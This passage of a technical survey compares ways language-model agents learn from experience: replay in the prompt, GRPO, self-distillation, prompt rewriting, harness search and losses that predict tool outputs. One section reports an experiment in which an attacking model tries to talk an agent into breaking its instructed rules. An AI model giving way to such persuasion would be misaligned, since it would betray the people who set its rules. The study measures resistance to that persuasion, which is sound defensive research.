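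For the warehouse, a language model with the requeue rule in its prompt could write training examples that predict an order's status, explain why an order is back in the queue, and work out which orders will miss the van. If the goal is to get the rule into the weights, these examples shouldn't all begin by stating it, or the model trained on them may only learn to read the rule from the prompt.

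### Rules instead of facts

An environment's dynamics are more like a grammar than a list of facts, and Ghosh and colleagues tested how well models learn grammars. In their main grammar, valid strings consist of blocks of digits such as 6 4 5 and 1 2 3, and further rules arrange these blocks into larger patterns. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the same example strings either in the prompt or as training data. The models weren't given instructions or the rules.

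The researchers scored each model by the chance that it gave a random valid string a higher probability than a random invalid one, so guessing would score 0.5. Each invalid string had one random error. The researchers avoided comparing the raw probabilities of valid strings because a long prompt changes these for reasons unrelated to learning.

With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. In the main comparison, the prompted models got at most 32 examples, so that the examples would fit in every model's context. Their family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. These scores aren't directly comparable with the fine-tuned ones, but fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods used the same number of examples. Two prompted models with long context windows stopped improving well before the end of a prompt with 1,536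 examples, or about 77,000 tokens.

This seems to contradict Lampinen and colleagues because the two studies tested different skills. A new string from the same grammar is more of what the model practised, while a reversal or syllogism requires it to use what it learned in a new way. Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on altered grammars, changing one to five rules so that 1 2 3 might become 1 3 2. Prompting and fine-tuning did equally well on this test, and both did well only on the grammar closest to the original. But the models had no indication that the rules had changed, and a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would have no reason to accept the new strings. The equal results are therefore weak evidence about which method allows more flexible use of a rule.

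One of Lampinen and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closer to learning dynamics, and its results partly agree with both. The model had to learn an invented operation on formulas, similar to taking a derivative. For example, it turns $35^x \sin x$ into

$$\sin x \cdot 35^x + x^{35} \cdot \text{meep}(x).$$

The test used combinations of functions that hadn't appeared together in the examples. Prompting usually did better with few examples, but its score barely changed with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. With eight training examples, fine-tuning worked better if the model first wrote down which types of function it saw. Writing them down after the answer didn't help, so the benefit probably came from reasoning before answering.

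Both studies found that prompting works less well with unfamiliar symbols. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, prompted models did worst when the grammar used tokens that are rare in pretraining, even with the same rules. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, prompting became much less accurate. This fits the theory that a prompt works by drawing on what the model learned in pretraining. So if a warehouse system uses codes such as "ST_07", a prompt that explains what they mean may work better than raw logs.

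### What changes inside the model

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines how each method changes a model's internal activity. The model saw pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, with each pair labelled "Baz" or "Rud", and had to infer the straight line that separates the two labels when the pairs are plotted on a graph. With up to 200 examples per label, Llama 3 8B reached similar accuracy with either method.

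The errors were different, though. The prompted model tended to draw the line close to the diagonal, as if it had been asked which number was larger. Fine-tuning also had biases, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the prompted model ignored the numbers and continued the pattern, so a developer who puts logs in a prompt should avoid arranging them in a regular pattern, such as alternating edited and unedited orders.

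The researchers then compared the model's internal activations for all 10,000 pairs. After full fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers collapsed into two groups, one for each label. With prompting, they still differed from one pair to another. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter reduced the collapse, but the activations still looked more like those from full fine-tuning than those from prompting.

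This might help explain why fine-tuned knowledge can be hard to use in new ways, since a model that keeps only the label has lost details that may be needed to answer other questions. But the evidence is only a correlation, and the task has only two possible answers. A warehouse model trained only to predict "on time" or "late" might lose such details, while one trained to predict the whole next screen would be more likely to keep them.

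### New facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S knew, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown ones. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell, roughly according to

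$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u.$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the examples are unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, but only because the model hadn't yet learned most of the new facts, so it is little help to a developer who wants to teach them. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained a model only on facts it didn't know. Its accuracy on the facts it had known best was 95.6% when they stopped early and 55.8% when they trained until it had learned the whole set.

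*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid most of this loss. In the main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on other facts it had known by about 15 percentage points. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop. The paper's method, self-distillation, first trains the model briefly on known facts and saves a copy. It then trains the model on all the facts, with a penalty when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. With this method, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA adapters didn't offer similar protection.

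The damage depended on how closely the new facts resembled old ones. The researchers taught the model which countries a million invented places were in. When the places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When the names were random codes, it fell by no more than 4. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Learning a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ to an old question by

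$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the $k$ vectors represent the two subjects, and $u_y$ and $u_a$ represent answer $y$ and the new fact's answer. The vector $\bar{u}$ is the average answer under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece too, in proportion to how similar it finds Bergadena and Milan.

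These experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested facts, not rules about how an environment behaves. But if the same holds for rules, the requeue rule is risky to teach, because it concerns orders and edits that look much like those in other order systems. After training, the model might predict requeues at sites that don't have the rule. A developer can check for this by including questions about other sites in the test.

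### From facts to dynamics

A model has to apply a transition rule in many different states, so Lampinen and colleagues' tests of reversals and syllogisms are a better guide to how well it learns an environment's dynamics than tests of recall. Their results favour putting the rule in the prompt, or training on data in which its consequences are already worked out. When the evidence for a rule is scattered across old logs, retrieval may offer some of the same flexibility. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that retrieving specific past experiences into context lets a model use them for purposes that didn't matter at the time.

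The main limitation is the amount of data. Lampinen and colleagues used datasets small enough to fit all or a useful part of them in a prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows that if all the examples fit in the context and the model retains them, fine-tuning can help only by using information that the prompted model fails to use. This assumes that the examples and the question all come independently from one task. Fine-tuning often did better on small datasets in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, so by this reasoning the prompted models probably weren't making full use of their examples.

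That limit stops applying once the data no longer fit in the context. Li and colleagues used 40,000 trajectories for each rule-bound environment. At 1,000 tokens per trajectory, that would be 40 million tokens, so a prompt could hold only a selection or summary of the data. The texts in these studies were also fixed in advance, whereas an agent's actions determine which transitions it can learn from.

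## Agents learning from the same experience in context, in weights or in both

A developer can put an agent's logs in the prompt, train the model on them, or do both. In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego compared these options using the same model, tasks and source of feedback for each.

### The tasks and the three methods

The model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, working without a reasoning phase. It had 109 tasks in four environments:

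- 22 bug reports for xarray, a Python library for handling scientific data
- 21 jobs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, such as sorting photos or splitting a bill
- 22 measurements in the simulated laboratory ScienceWorld, such as finding a melting point
- 44 faulty queries to repair for one financial database

Tasks in the same environment share its layout and rules, so experience with one can help with the next. The agent worked through each environment's tasks in five different random orders. It attempted each new task 16 separate times, and its score was the share of attempts that succeeded. It learned from these attempts only after finishing all 16. It also made at least one more round of 16 attempts at the task to gain experience, but these didn't count towards the score. The scores therefore measure how much earlier tasks helped with new ones.

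The simplest method is replay, in which the harness puts past attempts in the prompt, along with the environment's responses and each attempt's final result. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four versions by combining two choices. The harness kept either the best attempt from each round, even if it had failed, or one successful attempt per task. When the space for past attempts (about 76,000 tokens) ran out, it either dropped the oldest ones or stopped adding new ones.

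Both training methods update a LoRA adapter after each round. GRPO, described earlier, uses the 16 attempts in a round as its group. Self-distillation uses the model as its own teacher. After an attempt, the teacher copy receives the same task along with a successful attempt from the same group or, if there isn't one, the feedback on the failed attempt. With this extra information, it computes the probabilities for each next token in the original attempt. Training moves the model, which doesn't see the extra information, towards those probabilities.

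Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced this version of the method, called SDPO. They write the training signal for a token $y_t$ as

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the task, $f$ is the hindsight and $y_{<t}$ is the attempt so far. In their example, a user asks for code that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and then complains that the list shouldn't include $n$. Most of the code is still fine in hindsight, so the signal there is close to zero. But the token that extends the range to include $n$ becomes less likely. If its probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the signal would be $\log 0.25 \approx -1.4$. GRPO would give every token in the failed attempt the same negative score.

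### Replay gained the most

These are the average success rates in percent. Both replay versions in the table stop adding attempts when the space is full.

| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
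| Replay, successes only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Replay, successes only, with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |
| Replay, failures included | 35.6 | 62.6 | 48.0 | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Replay, failures included, with GRPO | 39.9 | 69.4 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 49.8 |

All four versions of replay beat GRPO alone on average, even with little experience. Attempts at xarray bugs are long, so the version that included failures had room for only about three earlier tasks, but it still raised success from 13.4% to 35.6%.

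On the database, GRPO alone scored 33.1% and the best replay version 32.7%, a difference smaller than the standard errors, which were more than a point each. Replay that included failures did no better than no adaptation. Replay may have had no advantage over GRPO because the database had twice as many tasks as the other environments, which gave GRPO twice as much training. Repairing a query may also depend more on getting its details right than on knowing the database. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

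### How much training adds to replay

The best combination scored 51.6%, 2.2 points more than the best replay version alone. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.3 and 1.0 points. Both methods used the same five task orders, so comparing them order by order is fairer. The differences were −0.6, 2.5, 0.4, 6.7 and 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 6 points, so the gain could be close to zero. The researchers also chose the best of eight combinations after seeing all the results, which tends to favour a lucky one.

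The evidence is much stronger for replay with failures included. Adding GRPO raised its average by 6.3 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 9 points by the same calculation, and success rose in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. With the other three replay versions, GRPO helped in 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations. GRPO also helped in two larger environments that the researchers tried with a single task order, adding 6.4 points on bug reports for another Python library and 4.3 on a toxicology database.

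However, the 6.3-point gain only raised the average to 49.8%, almost exactly what replay achieved without training when it kept only successful attempts. A developer who puts failed attempts in the prompt should therefore try leaving them out before training anything. Leaving them out worked better than adding GRPO in AppWorld, but worse on xarray.

An adapter trained alongside replay may also depend on it. Mirtaheri and colleagues removed either the adapter or the replayed attempts from some of the finished agents. On xarray, one agent solved 43.8% of its tasks with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the replayed attempts. In AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the untrained model. The agents had already practised these tasks, so the figures don't measure how well either part works on new ones.

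### Fewer lookups, but also fewer checks

With replay, agents less often looked up what earlier attempts had already shown them. In AppWorld they soon rarely read the apps' documentation, and in ScienceWorld they looked around less. GRPO alone changed these habits much less.

On the database, agents with replay also increasingly submitted repairs without first running a query. The last task in one sequence was to count loans for gold cards and for all other cards. The agent with replay submitted an answer immediately in all 16 of its attempts, while the unadapted agent and the agent with GRPO alone each ran a query first in all 16 of theirs.

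Adding GRPO to replay reversed the decline in checking. The share of attempts that ran a query fell at first, as it did with replay alone, then recovered towards the unadapted agent's level. In the other environments, agents still made fewer lookups but checked their work more, for example by more often running the same test before and after changing the code.

In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people, including the one who had paid it. In the attempt the paper describes, the agent with replay alone asked each of the three roommates for $31.25 and submitted without checking. That is a quarter of $125, so the agent may have copied the figure from an earlier task. With GRPO added, the agent calculated the correct share of $29.75 and read back its three requests before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for replay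 alone.

This partly fits the earlier distinction between rules and habits. Records of past attempts give the agent facts and rules, such as which commands an app accepts, but a record of a success doesn't show which steps the agent can safely skip next time. GRPO compares attempts made with the same records in the prompt. If the agent succeeded more often when it tested its answers, training makes testing more likely.

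Replay also affects habits, sometimes for the better. When the researchers gave the original model records from a different environment, its success on xarray rose, whichever of the other three environments the records came from. A record of melting chocolate contains no facts about xarray, a Python library, but it may have shown the model how to work through a task and finish it, since replay also reduced the number of unfinished attempts. This benefit isn't reliable, because records from other environments lowered success in AppWorld.

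It is also unclear how much the missing checks hurt performance. In the loan-counting task, every attempt failed, with or without a check, because the grader only accepted rows in an order that the task hadn't specified, and a check couldn't reveal that mistake. On the last database task of another sequence, the agent trained by replay with GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and succeeded in 2, while the one trained by replay with self-distillation never ran a query and succeeded in 6.

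Mirtaheri and colleagues don't claim that the extra checks caused the higher success rates, but they suggest testing this by requiring or blocking checks. Requiring checks would also be an alternative to training that takes little compute. For example, the warehouse harness could reject any edit until the agent has looked up whether staff have picked the order.

### A small model with little practice

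The study tested one model with 9 billion parameters on 21 to 44 tasks per environment. GRPO used 32 attempts and eight weight updates per task. That came to about 700 attempts in each smaller environment and 1,400 on the database, while reinforcement learning often uses tens of thousands. Training might do better over a longer deployment, especially once the prompt has no room for more experience.

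But the study's setup favored training in another way, because few deployed agents get 32 graded attempts at the same task. A warehouse developer would need a test copy of the order system and a grader to provide them. Replay can use a single attempt, although in this study the replayed attempts could also be chosen from groups of 16.

The study doesn't show whether a stronger model would make better use of past attempts, or whether it would already check its work and so gain less from GRPO. It also tested only raw records, not the notes or skill banks that other systems write from experience.

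### When self-distillation works

Self-distillation lowered AppWorld success from 57.7% to 44.8%, even though the method outperformed GRPO in Hübotter and colleagues' own tests. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 48.8% on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2% across two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

Several differences may explain this. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave self-distillation 48 attempts per task and three weight updates, while GRPO got 32 attempts and eight updates. Their feedback was also less informative in places. In the programming tests, feedback could include the error, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it, but on xarray it gave only the number of required tests that had passed.

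Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest another reason. A teacher that has seen the result doesn't need to look anything up, so a model trained to imitate it may learn not to look things up either. This is only a hypothesis, but self-distillation did reduce database queries without raising success. Hübotter and colleagues likewise found that self-distillation produced answers less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. Short answers are an advantage on a chemistry question, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may need the extra steps to find out what is there.

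The method also depends on how well the model can use hindsight. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests, its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, but it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Mixing the two methods' training signals helped the weakest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt stronger ones.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found a case where self-distillation worked far better than adding experience to the prompt. Their agent, also Qwen3-8B, had to follow several rules in its instructions while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model had up to three tries in each of 100 scenarios and changed its approach in response to feedback. These are the percentages of attacks that the agent resisted:

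| Method | All scenarios, after training | Scenarios not yet reached |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2 | – |
| Past feedback in the prompt | 24.1 | 28.3 |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 43.9 | 37.0 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 49.0 | 37.6 |
| Self-distillation | 75.2 | 61.2 |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because by the end the agent had trained on all the scenarios. Self-distillation was clearly best on both measures.

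Fallah and colleagues' agent needed to learn something different from Mirtaheri and colleagues', which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Fallah and colleagues' agent already had the rules in its prompt but needed to learn to keep following them under pressure. It had nothing to look up, so a teacher reminded that the message was an attack could show the right behaviour without skipping any useful exploration.

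The prompted agent was also at a disadvantage. It had 20,000 tokens for past experience, about a quarter of what Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed. That space held the attacker's messages and the feedback on them, but not the agent's full responses, so it contained no complete examples of a good defence. Replaying successful responses might have worked better.

Fallah and colleagues allowed only one conversation per scenario, as in a real deployment. GRPO needs several conversations from the same scenario to compare, so their system instead stored each conversation and reused it for several weight updates. With self-distillation, the final score was 75.2% when conversations were kept for up to 50 updates and 45.3% when they were kept for only one. A warehouse that can't repeat a customer's request could use this approach.

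### Turning experience into instructions

A developer can also use past attempts to improve the model's instructions, instead of showing the model the attempts themselves. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates this. It runs the current prompt on a few tasks, then gives the transcripts, scores and any written feedback to a language model, which identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a separate set of tasks. Later rewrites can start from any prompt that is the best on at least one task in that set, unless another prompt beats it overall. This keeps the search from getting stuck on a single idea.

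With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score on six kinds of task from 45.2 to 54.9, using between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts on each. GRPO reached 48.9 after 24,000 attempts on each. GEPA's lead was largest on questions that require facts from several documents, where it scored 62.3 and GRPO scored 43.3. One prompt that GEPA wrote for these questions, using GPT-4.1 mini, instructed the model to search for the missing linked fact instead of rephrasing the original question. That lesson fits easily into a sentence. Short advice may be less useful for competition mathematics, where GRPO scored 38 and GEPA scored 32.

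GRPO's score on the document questions started at 42.3 and rose by only one point after 24,000 attempts. A better training setup might have narrowed the gap. Agrawal and colleagues developed each prompt on a fixed set of tasks and then froze it for testing, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents had to perform while they learned. Most of the six tasks also tested general skills, not knowledge of one environment. GEPA's result shows that written lessons can improve performance more than many scored attempts, but it doesn't show how they compare with raw records of the same environment.

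Prompts can also move between models. The ones that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points without any changes.

A prompt can lose old lessons when the system keeps rewriting it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B to tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, carrying the same GEPA prompt forward. The score on financial questions rose sharply during the finance stage, then fell almost to its starting level after the biology stage. Using one prompt for three unrelated subjects is a harsh test, and a developer can keep a separate prompt for each environment. But lessons could also be lost within a single environment, such as a warehouse, if a rewrite for returns removes the advice on address changes. In the same study, GRPO was best at learning facts that had changed, though noisy rewards could disrupt its learning.

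### When the harness is the bottleneck

A poor result may also come from the harness. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, compared improving the harness with training the weights, and then alternated between the two. For the harness, Claude Opus 4.7 read records of past attempts and wrote new versions of the code, and the system kept the version that scored best on 256 training tasks. For the weights, the model trained on its own successful attempts. These are the percentages of test tasks that the agents solved:

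| Method | Answering questions by search | Competition mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| Weights only | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| Prompt and weights | 35.3 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| Whole harness and weights | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

On search questions, changing the harness matched training while using about 6% as many attempts. The original harness returned one passage, cut to 200 tokens, and stopped after two turns. Changing the harness raised the share of attempts that found a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%. Training raised this share only modestly but made the model much better at picking the answer out of the document.

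In mathematics, 96% of the untrained model's answers were unfinished because it ran out of space. New harness code didn't fix this, but training cut the share to 31%. Once the model had trained a little, changes to the harness also began to help.

The row for prompt and weights uses a method adapted from *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which found that a model reaches the same reward with less overall change to its behaviour when its prompt contains some of what it needs to learn. The model can also reach a higher final accuracy than with reinforcement learning alone. But on Kim and colleagues' search questions, where a better prompt couldn't change how many passages the search tool returned, the combination did slightly worse than training alone.

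These experiments used models of only 2 and 4 billion parameters, with 16,000 to 19,000 training tasks in each subject. A much stronger model wrote the harness code, so some of the gain may come from that model's abilities. Kim and colleagues also report each method's best test score from any point in the run, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. Still, the search result supports their advice to try a short harness search before a long training run. If the warehouse harness hides the time of the next batch, showing the agent that time may help more than either replay or GRPO.

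If both the model and the harness need work, it may be better to alternate between them in small steps. When Kim and colleagues alternated, the agents solved 48.3% of search questions and 24.8% of mathematics problems, compared with 43.0% and 15.6% when all the training was finished before the harness was changed. They attribute this to a long training run fitting the model too closely to a harness that is about to change.

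## Choosing a training method and data

A developer training a model on an environment can have it imitate recorded actions, predict the environment's recorded responses, or attempt tasks and learn from its successes. All three methods can use the same logs, but the model learns different things from each. The best choice depends mainly on whether the model doesn't know a rule of the environment or knows it but fails to act on it.

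### Training on actions or on responses

Supervised fine-tuning on a trajectory minimises a loss of the form

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the log and the mask $m_t$ is 1 or 0. The model reads every token, but only those with a mask of 1 count towards the loss. Suppose a warehouse log shows an agent editing a picked order at 10:20 and looking it up again at 11:05. For the second step, the developer can choose between two masks:

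| Part of the log | Counts when training on actions | Counts when training on responses |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's request and all earlier steps, including the edit | no | no |
| The agent's command to look up the order | yes | no |
| The system's reply, which gives the status as "in queue" | no | yes |

With the first mask, the model learns that an operator looks up an order after the hourly batch. If the operators in the log also asked staff to hold edited parcels, the model can learn to do that too, without learning the rule that makes it useful. With the second mask, the model learns to expect the order back in the queue but gets no practice in deciding how to respond.

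*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, insists on excluding tool results from the training loss. It warns that a model trained on tool results learns to make them up instead of calling the tool, and that the loss still falls when this happens. A harness can prevent the crudest form of this by cutting off the model's output after each call and inserting the real result. But training only on the environment's responses can still make an agent much worse at its tasks. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B only to reproduce next states lowered its success on household tasks from 13.0% to 2.8%.

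Training on both function calls and their results can work much better than training on calls alone. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of an open model on function calls, and another on the same calls plus logs of what calls had returned. The second copy scored 73.9% on a function-calling test, compared with 66.5% for the first. The gap was largest on requests that no available tool could satisfy, where the second copy scored 76% and the first 58%, so learning about results made it invent fewer calls. The second copy did somewhat worse on a small set of requests that did need a call, which suggests that it had also become more cautious about making calls.

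The model can use such predictions before it acts. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, the model, after further training, drafted several calls, predicted the result of each, and submitted the one it rated most likely to pass. Its score rose from 84.3% with one draft to 88.2% with eight, and barely changed with more. Because only the submitted call runs, this approach suits actions that an agent can't undo, such as the warehouse edit.

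### Putting true states into the model's reasoning

The model's own attempts can provide the training data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, propose a method called SPA, which has four steps:

1. The model plays a game. Before each action, it describes the current state and predicts the next one.
2. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true states from the simulator, but keep its plans and actions.
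3. They fine-tune the model on the corrected text. The loss covers the reasoning and the actions, and leaves out the environment's own messages.
4. They train the model further with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The model therefore learns to predict the true next state as part of its own reasoning, just before it acts. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B on Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) and a small version of Sudoku:

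| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0% |
| The same, with a clearer description of the state | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| SPA, which also uses the clearer description | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

In Sokoban, most of the gain came from adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the observation, which is a change to the prompt. In FrozenLake, most of the gain came from learning the transitions. A developer should therefore improve the observations first and then see how much training still needs to fix.

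Extra fine-tuning on bad data lowered the model's success rate. In Sokoban, the final rate was 52.7% without this fine-tuning, 39.2% when Chen and colleagues left the model's own mistaken states in the training text, and 20.2% when the data came from random moves. These figures come from single runs of small models. The method also requires access to true states, which a warehouse developer could take from the database but a developer working with someone else's website usually couldn't get.

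### What a success signal can teach

Reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't require a record of the right actions, but it does require a grader and some successful attempts. If an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, about 72% of groups of sixteen attempts contain no success ($0.98^{16} \approx 0.72$), and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups. Even a successful attempt gives little information about what caused the success, so an agent that happened to ask staff to hold a parcel may learn to do so again without learning anything about the batch.

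In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on tasks in a command-line terminal. This raised its success on similar new tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% but barely changed how well it predicted the terminal's replies to another model's commands. When they also trained it on the terminal's replies, its average loss per token in predicting replies on the similar tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07. This means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 75% to 93%.

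Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The debate centres on Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one task from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 5% to 0%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each task, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

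Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). According to Chen and colleagues' summary, trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many, and training produced no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that Pass@k can be an incomplete measure. For example, it counts lucky guesses, which become common when a model has hundreds of attempts at a short answer. Zhai and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to agents that use tools.

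Chen and colleagues' results depend on the environment. In Sokoban, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success on one attempt but lowered its Pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. In the more familiar household and shopping environments, both measures rose. With SPA, Pass@8 in Sokoban reached 69.5%, so the drop wasn't inevitable.

Reinforcement learning seems to work much better when the model can already do the task some of the time. In Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning alone raised the share of small Sudoku puzzles that a 7-billion-parameter model solved from 8% to 74%. A 3-billion-parameter model that solved none at first reached only 6%. After training to imitate recorded games, the smaller model solved 29%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 97%.

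A developer can check for this by having the untrained agent attempt each practice task perhaps 50 times. If the agent never succeeds at a task, it probably needs the rule in its prompt or some supervised training before reinforcement learning can help. Repeating the test after training shows whether the agent can still solve the tasks it used to solve occasionally.

### Rewarding actions and predicting results together

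A reinforcement learning run already records the environment's responses, so the model can learn to predict them without further attempts. Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) describes experiments with this combination by an AI company. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each token the model writes has an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Tool outputs have an advantage of zero. Prime Intellect gives them a small positive value $\alpha$ instead. Leaving out the terms that keep training stable, the loss becomes

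$$L = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{act}}}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{actions}} A_t \log p_t \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{N_{\text{out}}}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{outputs}} \log p_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage, $p_t$ is the probability of the recorded token, and the two $N$s count the tokens of each kind. With $\alpha = 0.05$, every token of tool output counts as +0.05 whether or not the attempt succeeded, compared with +0.75 or −0.25 for the model's own tokens in the earlier GRPO example. Averaging the two parts separately keeps long outputs from drowning out the actions.

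Shrivastava and colleagues use nearly the same loss. Adding it to GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's successes from 12 to 23 and Qwen3-14B's from 23 to 48 on TerminalBench 2.0, a hard set of 89 terminal tasks with five attempts each. A model that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations improved only from 34 to 35, so predicting results may teach some of what demonstrations teach.

Prime Intellect's main test used Forth, an old programming language that language models are weak in. The agent could submit code, run it and search the documentation, but it never saw the tests that determined its reward, so it had to work out whether its code was right. The company first trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with a weight of 0.05 on the outputs of the two code tools. After about 50 steps, the model's scores on held-out Forth problems began to collapse, though its scores in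 other environments didn't.

With a weight of 0.005, the model usually did better on held-out problems than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. It also took slightly fewer turns and submitted less code that failed to compile. Its held-out scores suddenly dropped after about 500 steps, nearly ten passes through the 419 training problems. Prime Intellect suspects overfitting but can't rule out a random crash.

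A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, tolerated weights of both 0.05 and 1.0 for 500 steps. After training on easier Forth problems, it did better on harder ones than it did with reinforcement learning alone, although its reward during training was about the same. It also scored better on the word game Wordle, but worse in an environment that needs many different tools. A weight that is safe for one model may therefore ruin another, and the training reward may not show the damage. Starting with a low weight and checking held-out tasks often is safer.

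A prediction loss seems to need a reward alongside it. When Prime Intellect removed the reward in short early runs, task performance clearly fell. Shrivastava and colleagues had more success using the prediction loss alone on a model that had already trained with both. The model gained 4 to 10 points on three sets of new tasks but lost 4 on a fourth, and they chose the best checkpoint in each case.

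### Outputs to work out and outputs to memorise

Prime Intellect expected this method to work poorly for web search, since a model can't predict a page's contents from the query. Qwen3-4B still did better on held-out questions with the method, at a weight of 0.05, than with reinforcement learning alone. But shortly before step 600, its held-out scores crashed while its training reward rose faster than before, which is typical of overfitting.

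Prime Intellect says this happened after about one pass through the data, but at 16 questions per step, 600 steps is more than four passes through the 2,230 questions. The contrast with Forth is still large, because the same model showed no overfitting on the code tools after 38 passes.

The company concludes that a model can train many times on outputs it can work out, such as the result of running a program, but should train only once on outputs it can only memorise, such as the text of web pages. In the warehouse, an order's status after the batch is a good training target because it follows from the order's history. Confirmation numbers and customers' names are not good targets, and the developer can mask them while keeping the status.

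The web-search gain may also have little to do with learning the environment. Training on tool outputs made models better at predicting Wikipedia articles, and web search had the largest effect. Prime Intellect suggests that it restores some general ability from pretraining that later training had weakened. All these results come from a few runs, and the Forth environment changed between them, so the rule is a reasonable working guide but needs more testing.

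### Reducing the effect of noise

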